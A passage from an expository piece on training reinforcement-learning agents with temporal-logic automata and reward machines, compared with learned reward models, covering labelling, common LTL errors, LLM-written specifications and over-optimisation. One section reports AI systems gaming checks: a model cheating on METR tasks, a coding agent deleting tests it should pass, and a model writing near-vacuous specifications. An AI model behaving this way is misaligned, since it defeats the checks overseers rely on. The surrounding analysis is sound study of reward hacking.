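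In the experiments, a handwritten program labelled the recordings, but outside a simulator, people might have to label them. The GeoGrid recordings contain about 500,000 steps, so labelling every step for five propositions would take about 2.5 million yes-or-no answers, though a smaller set might well be enough. The same labels could be reused for all tasks that share those propositions. People would still be labelling data, but they would be recognising objects instead of comparing runs. Li and colleagues warn that wrong labels can lead to unintended or harmful behaviour even when the formula is precise.

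### Tracking a probability instead of a state

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that labelling by using a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to identify the steps of a recording at which each proposition is true. They expect it to make mistakes, so their program keeps a probability for each state the machine could be in and updates it after every label.

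Suppose the detector reports *key* on 90% of the steps when the robot is at the key and on 5% of the others, and the robot is at the key on 2% of all steps. If the machine was certainly in q₀, one report of *key* gives a probability of

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

that the robot has really reached the key. The program therefore puts 27% on q₁ and leaves 73% on q₀. The agent's reward is the change in the expected total reward. If the robot now opens the chest, and the program is certain that it is the chest, the robot earns 0.27 instead of 1.

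The method also uses knowledge about how propositions depend on one another. A language model receives a description of the environment's physical constraints and builds them into the machine. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of "drawer open" cannot complete the task early. If every object has both a colour and a shape, a report of a shape without a colour is suspect. An earlier scheme that Parac and colleagues describe used only the predicted labels.

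The update treats each report as independent evidence, which works better for random errors than for systematic ones. If the robot looks at the brass lamp for ten steps and gets ten reports of *key*, the probability of q₁ rises to 96%, although ten views of the same lamp are hardly better evidence than one. The assumed chance of being at the key also depends only on the machine's state, not the robot's position, so the program cannot discount a key reported where there are never keys.

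Parac and colleagues report that their method had higher success rates than other methods that take rewards from vision-language models. This held in all three of their domains, which were grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world. The method still needs some correct labels, because they estimate the detector's error rates by comparing its outputs with those labels on a set of runs.

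### How people misread temporal logic

Even with perfect labels, the formula may be wrong. At a research talk on robot planning, the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed. Two people who were there went on, with two colleagues, to study how common such mistakes are. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report four rounds of tests over two years:

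- In 2020, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them, which produced a first list of possible misconceptions.
- In 2021, 57 students in the same course answered 19 questions each about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.
- Later that year, 29 researchers who had met LTL before answered nine questions each. Most of them worked at least partly in formal verification.
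- In 2022, 11 students from the course explained their reasoning aloud while they answered 19 questions about a toy locomotive.

From the second round on, there were three tasks. Participants put formulas into English, put English sentences into LTL, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The first two tasks had these error rates:

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
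|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and specifying a task requires writing them. The most common error, found in 64 of the 398 written formulas, was misusing the "always" operator, usually by leaving it out. At least one answer to every question in every round omitted it.

People also misread "until". φ U ψ requires ψ to become true at some point, but half of the 2021 students, nine of the 11 students in 2022 and two researchers treated this as optional when they translated formulas into English. Others believed that φ has to stop being true once ψ is true, which the operator doesn't require.

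Some participants wrote "x and y" for "x and then y", which puts both events in the same step. Others expected "eventually" to pick out the first suitable moment. Asked to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", they gave

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

This formula only requires a last red state, so the light may go on and off many times before that state. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Four of the researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

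Their own paper seems mistaken in calling (G red) U ¬red unsatisfiable. An "until" formula is true immediately if its second part is true, so this one holds whenever the red light is off at the first step.

### Three wrong formulas for the same task

The table compares the correct formula for the robot's task with three plausible mistakes. The labels in the good run are, in order, nothing, *key*, nothing and *chest*. The burning run has *fire* instead of nothing at the third step, and the reversed run visits the chest first and the key last.

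| Formula | Mistake | Good run | Burning run | Reversed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(key ∧ F chest) ∧ G ¬fire | none | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| F(key ∧ F chest) ∧ ¬fire | "always" left out | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| F key ∧ F chest ∧ G ¬fire | order lost | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| F(key ∧ chest) ∧ G ¬fire | "and then" written as "and" | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The last mistake is the least dangerous, because no run can succeed and the designer will soon look for the reason. Leaving out "always" is worse, because the formula then forbids fire only at the first step, when the robot is on an empty square anyway. If the shortest route in the training environment happens to avoid fire, the robot would behave perfectly and nobody would notice the fault. In a building where the shortest route crosses fire, the robot would walk through it, and the automaton would count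 the run as a success.

### Judging a specification as a whole

Many papers justify formal specifications partly by claiming that people can read and check them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested them on people other than the authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom described themselves as familiar with formal methods.

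Each participant saw 30 situations from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan would satisfy it and still lose. They first received an introduction to the rules and notation, with practice questions and feedback, and earned money for correct answers.

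Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling all of them valid would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

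The same habit would lead a reader to overlook a missing fire clause in the robot's task. Someone who reads F(key ∧ F chest) and imagines the robot fetching the key and opening the chest will find nothing wrong. To see the fault, they have to look for a run that satisfies the formula but in which the robot still does something bad.

Notation was probably not the main obstacle. Participants in the experiment saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

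People who knew formal methods did better on average, though the correlation was modest (ρ = 0.28) and their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between when they were right and when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right. An expert's confidence in a specification is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, at least on an unfamiliar task like this one.

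### Engineers with tools

Neither study measured how often a wrong formula goes unnoticed in ordinary engineering work. Greenman and colleagues' participants worked without a solver, a program that can find runs that satisfy or violate a formula. The students in 2021 could check their formulas' syntax but were asked not to check the meaning. Siu and colleagues' participants were new to the task, had no software to help them and faced no consequences for approving a bad specification. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots, and cite earlier experiments on another specification language in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

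An engineer who left out "always" could ask a solver for a few accepted runs that include fire. If the solver returned *key*, *fire*, *chest*, the mistake would be obvious. But the engineer would have to think to ask about fire, and a tool that returned only one ordinary successful run would encourage the habit that misled the capture-the-flag participants. Greenman and colleagues also point out that the solver finds no counterexample if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

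Reinforcement learning also tests the formula, since the trained agent keeps producing runs that satisfy it. If the agent walks through fire and still earns full reward, the formula is faulty. This test takes a lot of computation, and it finds only the faults that an agent can exploit for reward in the training environment.

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, instead of approving or rejecting a single one, and showing example runs next to each. Both ideas seem sensible, but the group has not yet tested them.

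### Translating English into formulas

A language model can write the first draft. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, translate English into signal temporal logic with LLaMA 3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of sentences and formulas, the model still made three kinds of error:

- **Wrong operator.** The sentence required a signal to remain below 0.3 from one to three time units later. The model wrote "eventually" instead of "always", so a single moment below 0.3 would be enough.
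- **Missing condition.** A brake had to engage if the radar detected an obstacle while the car was in reverse gear. The model left out the gear.
- **Extra constraints.** The temperature had to rise above 30°C at some time between two and four hours. The model also required it to stay above 30°C for that whole period.

To reduce such errors, Fang and colleagues added four reward models. The translator produces several formulas for each sentence, and a program ranks them separately by four measures: the share of correct atomic propositions each formula contains, its similarity in length to a reference formula, its textual overlap with that reference, and how similar an English version of it is to the original sentence. Each reward model learns one of these rankings through the Bradley–Terry model, and the translator then trains on their combined output. Fang and colleagues report significantly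 better results than earlier methods on two datasets, on both automatic measures and human evaluation.

The measures are not well suited to catching the first kind of error. The formula with "eventually" has all the right propositions and the right length, and its text differs from the reference by one symbol, so it gets a perfect score on two measures and a nearly perfect score on a third. Only the comparison of English sentences might separate the two formulas clearly, and it relies on a neural network's estimate of how similar the sentences are. A logical check would catch the difference by looking for a signal that satisfies one formula and violates the other.

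Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025), to write complete reward machines for the four GeoGrid tasks, five times per task, and checked the results by hand. GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks. On the fourth, which needed a machine with about ten states and 18 transitions, each of its five attempts had one wrong transition. All of o3's machines were correct.

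That is encouraging, since newer models should do at least as well, but four tasks in a small grid with clearly defined propositions are a weak test. GPT-4o's failures also included an error that is easy to overlook, one wrong transition out of 18, and an agent may learn to exploit such an error. The English descriptions can also be wrong. The paper gives the order of colours in one task as red, blue, green in one place and red, green, blue in another, and a perfect translator would turn these into two different machines.

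### Generating the machine and the detector together

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the labelling function too. Given a description and a picture of the environment, GPT-4o produces a reward machine, the Python code that detects each event, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model, or a person in its place, criticises the draft, and the process repeats for several rounds.

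The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it learned about one key when another task needs a similar one. With these machines, agents solved three long grid tasks on which the other methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, they learned to gather wood, stone and iron, and finally to mine a diamond. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

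People had to step in for some of the environments:

| Environment | Problem with the generated machine | Human correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | The agent could drop the key, and the machine had no transition for it | Pointed out the missing case |
| Search rooms along a corridor for a key | Rewards came too rarely | Suggested rewards for entering new rooms |
| Robot-arm tasks | The robot grasped an object and never moved it to its destination | Changed the sizes of the rewards |

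The running example has the same problem with a dropped key. Its automaton records that the robot once took the key, so a robot that takes the key, drops it and walks to the chest still passes. Adding a transition from q₁ back to q₀ when the robot loses the key fixes this. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cancel the bonus of 0.1 for taking the key with a penalty of 0.1 for losing it. With discounting, the later penalty counts for slightly less than the earlier bonus, so exact cancellation would need the factor γ from Ng and colleagues' formula.

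In the robot-arm tasks, by contrast, the researchers judged that the machine's events were right and only the rewards were wrong. A language model can produce a sensible sequence of subgoals and still leave people to calibrate the reward values, which is the work that RLAF's rankings were meant to remove.

In a larger test, several open models wrote machines and detectors for 1,000 grid tasks, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models did better. Mistral-Small was better at producing a valid machine than at writing the code for its labels. No person corrected any of the results. The judge was a Qwen model, as was Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators, so the judge may miss some of the mistakes that Qwen3-32B makes.

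Generated code does not remove the perception problem either. According to Parac and colleagues, *ARM-FM* builds its labelling functions from the environment's source code. In a grid world, such functions can look up whether the agent holds a key. A robot with only a camera cannot look this up and would need a detector like those in the earlier examples.

### Inferring the automaton from recorded runs

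Some methods infer a specification from examples, so nobody has to write one. Gaon and Brafman's agent infers one from runs that did or did not earn a reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues mention other methods that learn a reward machine and a policy at the same time. Parac and colleagues list three more that infer machines from an agent's runs, all of which assume that a labelling function already exists.

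The examples limit what such a method can find. Suppose it receives 20 successful runs, in which the robot takes the key and opens the chest, and 20 runs that ended before the robot finished. The robot doesn't touch fire in any of them. A three-state automaton for F(key ∧ F chest) classifies all 40 correctly, so a method that prefers small automata would not add a failure state. The resulting automaton would accept the run in which the robot burns. One rejected example with fire in it would rule this automaton out, but someone would have to think of including one, or the robot would have to burn during an earlier run.

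An algorithm called L* can obtain missing examples by choosing sequences and querying whether the automaton should accept them. It could query *key*, *fire*, *chest* even if no robot had ever produced that run. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe a 2025 method that uses expert demonstrations and has a language model answer these queries. The answer about fire then depends on whether the language model has enough information about what the user wants.

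A person may also have trouble checking a formula inferred from data. Siu and colleagues give an example produced by one inference method. It has three parts, one of which requires a variable z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The formula may separate the good recordings from the bad ones, but few readers could tell from it whether the method had found the rule they had in mind.

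## Automaton feedback and learned reward models compared

Alinejad and colleagues call automaton feedback a scalable and efficient alternative to traditional reward modelling. The case for it is that its labels are consistent and cheaper than human ones, that people can inspect the rule behind them, and that agents will find this rule harder to exploit than a neural network's estimates.

A direct test would train one agent on human labels and another on a specification for the same task. Neither the RLAF experiments nor those on driving rules did this. Christiano and colleagues came close in 2017 when they compared human labels with labels from a program, but the program used the true reward instead of a specification. The evidence on each claim therefore comes mostly from separate studies of the two methods.

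### What labels cost

Human labels can be cheap. In 2017, the labels for training an agent on an Atari game cost $36, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

An automaton's labels cost almost nothing each, but an engineer must first write the formula, program the labelling function and test both. If this takes 16 hours, a contractor who needs four seconds per comparison could make 14,400 comparisons in the same time, more than twice as many as an Atari game needed, and would probably charge less per hour. Human labels are therefore likely to be cheaper for a single short task like the backflip. A specification is more likely to save money when each comparison takes minutes, as it might with two long plans, or when many tasks share the same propositions.

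Another alternative to human labels is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model chooses between two outputs, usually guided by a plain English description of what makes one better. Its choices are then used in training as human labels would be. The language model can judge politeness or clarity, and it needs neither a formula nor a labelling function. However, its standards are hard to inspect because they are encoded in its weights, a reworded prompt may change its answer, and it may miss the same errors as the model it is helping to train. An automaton has none of these problems, but it can only judge what its propositions describe.

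Neural networks can also produce labels in large numbers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Labeling 300,000 pairs would take a person about 330 hours, even at four seconds a pair. On price alone, automata have a clear advantage over people but a much smaller one over other software.

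### Random mistakes and wrong rules

People often disagree about which output is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

If every pair has a right answer and labellers make independent mistakes, 73% agreement means each labeller is right about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A majority vote of three such labellers is right 93% of the time, and a vote of five is right 97% of the time. Training a reward model on many single labels also reduces the effect of individual mistakes, because the model averages over similar pairs.

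Averaging over many labels does not correct an error in the specification. For example, the earlier formula that omits "always" forbids fire only at the first step, so its automaton ranks a run that crosses fire and reaches the chest above a safe run that stops short. The automaton labels every such pair the same way, so more labels only reinforce the error in the reward model.

People also make shared mistakes. If the camera doesn't show the fire, all five labellers will miss it and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. When 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a majority vote ignores the second group's preference.

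Errors in an automaton are easy to correct once someone has found them. If the specification is missing an "always", for example, the designer can add it and relabel the whole batch with little computing time. If people have labelled 5,000 pairs under bad instructions, someone has to pay them to label the pairs again.

### Inspecting the judge

An engineer can list every state of a small automaton, search its accepted runs with a solver, or compare two versions and find a run that only one of them accepts. Nobody can run these checks exactly on a reward model with billions of weights. The user studies of temporal logic show that people overlook what a formula leaves out even when the formula is readable, so the automaton's advantage depends on engineers running these checks.

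The advantage is also smaller for RLAF than for a reward machine, because reading the automaton doesn't show how well the reward model learned its rankings.

The automaton makes it easy to check the reward model. After each round of training, a program can generate new runs from the current policy, rank them with the automaton, and count how many pairs the reward model puts in the wrong order. With human labels, each check requires people to compare a new batch of runs.

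### When optimisation goes too far

Training reinforces any behaviour that the reward model overrates, so the learned reward can keep rising after real quality has started to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

To measure it, they need to know the real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and recorded what the gold model thought of the results. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows the curve

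R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, it gives:

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The first unit of divergence produces more than half of the possible gain. The learned reward alone would give no reason to stop at 20.

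Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits this curve to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in systems that only choose the best of several outputs. It also covers work by Wolf and colleagues on retraining the reward model with new human feedback. Retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

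### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The learner receives M comparisons and may then move from its starting policy by a KL divergence of at most K.

The argument for a limit is short. A response that appears in none of the comparisons is, as far as the learner can tell, an average one. The learner therefore can't expect to do better than the best response among those it has compared, of which there are at most 2M. The best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. The limit on divergence gives a bound of the same form, σ√(2K). Together, they limit the average gain to

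σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

If every response is relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ, so a thousand times as many labels raises the limit by less than 40%. The formula can also guide how far to optimise, since the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 7.6 with 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 with a million.

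The upper limit is the same for error-free labels and noisy Bradley–Terry labels. Noise affects how closely a learner can approach that limit, but the achievable gain grows at the same rate. In this model, therefore, an automaton's consistency helps less than one might expect when labels are plentiful. It may matter more with a few thousand labels, where Lee and colleagues found that noise often hurt learning badly.

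Aouad and colleagues tested the law with the 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the resulting comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. These tests still used a model's preferences instead of people's, and the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about the quality of responses they don't include. A robot's runs share squares, subgoals and actions, so its reward model should generalise better than the theory assumes.

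Over-optimisation can occur even when the labels are correct, so RLAF is exposed to it too. The dynamic variant should reduce the problem, since it resembles the repeated retraining that Wolf and colleagues studied. RLAF lacks the other common safeguard, a limit on how far the policy may move from a trusted starting point, but that limit would make little sense for an agent that starts with random behaviour.

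A reward machine computes rewards directly from the specification rather than from a learned estimate, so more training brings the agent closer to whatever behavior the machine rewards.

### Exact checkers can be exploited too

An automaton may still reward something other than what its designer wanted. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that show how large the difference can be. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours, more than 20 times as long, if it counted as success. METR does not consider these figures robust.

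Earlier examples on a smaller scale include the language model that wrote specifications almost any code would satisfy and the parked car that obeyed 12 of 15 traffic rules. In both cases the checker applied its criterion exactly, but the criterion allowed something its designers did not want.

Temporal formulas have the same weakness. An agent can satisfy the citation rule G(search → F cite) by citing an irrelevant page, or by never searching. A designer can require at least one search, but relevance is a matter of judgement, so a classifier would have to assess it, and the agent could then exploit the classifier.

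The danger depends partly on the agent's abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, can look for unintended ways to pass a test. A Q-learner on an 8 × 8 grid can exploit a badly written formula but little else, because it can only move around the grid, and its moves can't alter the automaton or the table of labels.

Because an automaton reads the whole run, a designer can directly forbid a trick, but only one they know about in advance. For example, if a coding agent has been deleting tests it should pass, the rule G ¬delete_test rejects every run in which it deletes one, provided the labelling function detects the deletion.

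On the evidence so far, an exact rule is probably harder to exploit than a learned reward model when the environment is simple and the propositions are reliable. Exactness offers much less protection against a capable agent with access to a computer. Stronger optimisation gradually uncovers more of a reward model's many small errors, whereas an agent that finds even one loophole in a specification can collect the full reward every time.

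### Hard rules from a formula, preferences for the rest

A designer can combine the two methods, using a formula to specify what must never happen and people's comparisons to choose among the runs that satisfy the formula.

Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) multiplies each rule's robustness value, or margin, by a positive weight before taking the smallest result. An algorithm chooses the weights that reproduce as many of the user's comparisons as possible.

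Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from both a fire and some stairs. In run A, its closest distances are 4 metres from the fire and 2 metres from the stairs, so its margins are 3 and 1. Run B has margins of 1 and 4. In run C, the robot touches the fire but stays at least 9 metres from the stairs, so its margins are −1 and 8.

| Weight on fire | Weight on stairs | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
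| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The weights determine whether A or B ranks higher, but C always comes last because no positive weight can make a negative margin positive. Counterintuitively, doubling the weight on fire favours B, the run that went closer to the fire, because it makes the fire margin less likely to be the smallest.

Finding good weights is difficult because nested formulas multiply unknown weights together. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, take logarithms to turn the products into sums. Logarithms require positive numbers, so the method first removes every part of the formula whose value has the opposite sign to the total, since such parts cannot affect the total. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that solvers can solve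 optimally given enough time.

In a test with a simulated robot, the researchers made five pairs of routes and chose the preferences themselves. Reversing one of the five preferences changed the robot's route.

Their other test used results from Formula 1 races at Monza. They learned weights from the finishing orders in 2021, 2022 and 2024, then used the formula to rank the cars in the 2025 race. One version of the formula included lap times and the other did not. The table shows the share of pairs in the correct order, with the best of 10,000 random sets of weights as a baseline:

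| Cars | Lap times in the formula | Training races | 2025 race | Random search, 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that finished | yes | 92.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Only those that finished | no | 93.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| All | yes | 85.3% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| All | no | 90.2% | 64.7% | 78.9% |

The solver always beat random search on the training races, but it clearly beat it on the 2025 race in only one of the four cases. In the last row, the formula fitted the training races well but predicted the 2025 race poorly. The method can therefore overfit, though one test race with at most 20 cars is little evidence either way. Neither experiment used comparisons made by people.

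### Preferences that the weights cannot express

A formula with adjustable weights can't express every ranking of runs, even when all the runs satisfy it. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four runs, whose margins on two rules are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The paper lists seven of the 24 possible rankings as achievable.

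The correct number of possible rankings seems to be six, because only the ratio of the two weights matters, and as that ratio increases from zero, the ranking changes five times, at 1/16, 1/4, 1, 4 and 16. Whichever number is right, no choice of weights produces the ranking of a user who likes the two extreme runs best and the two balanced ones least.

Writing the rule twice, joined by "or", solves the problem. If φ is the original formula, "φ or φ" has the same meaning, but each copy has its own weights, and all 24 rankings become possible. "φ and φ" adds just as many weights but no new rankings. Designers therefore have to consider how they write a formula as well as what it means.

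Karagulle and colleagues also give a test for whether a formula can produce every ranking of a given set of runs. Their formula failed the test on 12 routes that satisfied the robot's task. Several of the routes were nearly identical, which makes it hard to rank them in every order. But a formula can fail the test even when it can produce every ranking, so this one may still be able to do so for the 12 routes. The same formula can produce every ranking of some other set of 45 signals, though a real robot may not be able to follow all of them.

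The hard rules are designed to exclude far more rankings. If six of 12 runs satisfy the formula, all six must rank above the runs that violate it, which leaves at most 720 × 720 = 518,400 of the 479 million possible rankings. This protects users who can't tell which runs are safe, but it also means no number of comparisons can correct a wrong rule. If users keep preferring runs that violate the formula, a designer should check whether the formula is wrong.

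### Inferring a reward machine from comparisons

An algorithm can also learn the automaton itself from people's comparisons. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) adapted the query-based L* algorithm. In their version, REMAP, the teacher says which of two sequences is better, or that they are equally good, instead of saying whether the automaton should accept a single sequence.

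Suppose that the teacher has the key–chest–fire task in mind and sorts sequences into three classes, with "burnt" below "unfinished" and "unfinished" below "complete". REMAP could learn the automaton like this:

1. It compares the shortest sequences. *Fire* ranks below all the others, which tie, so REMAP proposes an automaton with two states.
2. The teacher rejects the proposal and gives a counterexample, *key* followed by *chest*, along with its correct class, "complete".
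3. REMAP compares *key, chest* with *chest* alone. The first is better, so having the key must be a separate state.
4. It continues until the teacher finds no more counterexamples.

REMAP treats the value of each sequence as an unknown. Every comparison adds a constraint, such as "this unknown is greater than that one", and every tie merges two unknowns. A constraint solver then finds values that fit. REMAP makes at most as many proposals as the number of states plus the number of classes minus 1, which is six here. If the teacher always finds a counterexample when one exists, REMAP is certain to end with the smallest correct automaton.

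Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from the reward-machine literature, with a program as the teacher. REMAP used about 0.21 · N · ln N comparisons, where N is the number of different sequences it considered. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would need 1,000 direct answers.

A human teacher could easily compare two short sequences but would struggle to find a sequence that a proposed automaton gets wrong. Many of the capture-the-flag participants failed at this kind of search. REMAP can instead have the teacher check random sequences, but to be 95% sure that the final automaton is wrong on at most 1% of such sequences, the teacher would have to check 369 for the first proposed automaton and 716 for the sixth.

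Reward machines can produce unnatural comparisons. The value of a sequence is the reward given at its last step, so *key, chest* ranks above the same sequence with an empty step added at the end, though most people would call the two equally good. Grouping sequences into classes such as "unfinished" and "complete" avoids this problem.

REMAP also assumes that the teacher never contradicts itself. If five people, each with the 84% accuracy estimated above, voted on each of 1,460 comparisons, the majority would still be wrong on more than 40, and even one error could make REMAP merge two values that should be separate. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

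### Automata as advice

In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a Non-Markovian Environment*, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) allow for the automaton being wrong. The user gives the agent one or more DFAs describing the user's beliefs about the reward. The agent treats these as advice and still learns the reward function from the rewards it receives. It converges to an optimal policy even if the advice is incomplete or incorrect. Well-chosen advice reduced the number of training steps and cut the computing time for learning the reward function by up to a factor of about 100.

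If the advice leaves out fire, the agent can discover the omission when a run that involves fire earns no reward. In RLAF, the automaton is the only source of labels, so nothing during training would contradict it.

A small number of human labels could provide that check. At four seconds each, a person can compare 200 pairs in about 13 minutes. If the person's disagreements with the automaton look random, they may be mistakes by the person. If most of them involve runs that pass through fire, the formula is probably missing a rule.
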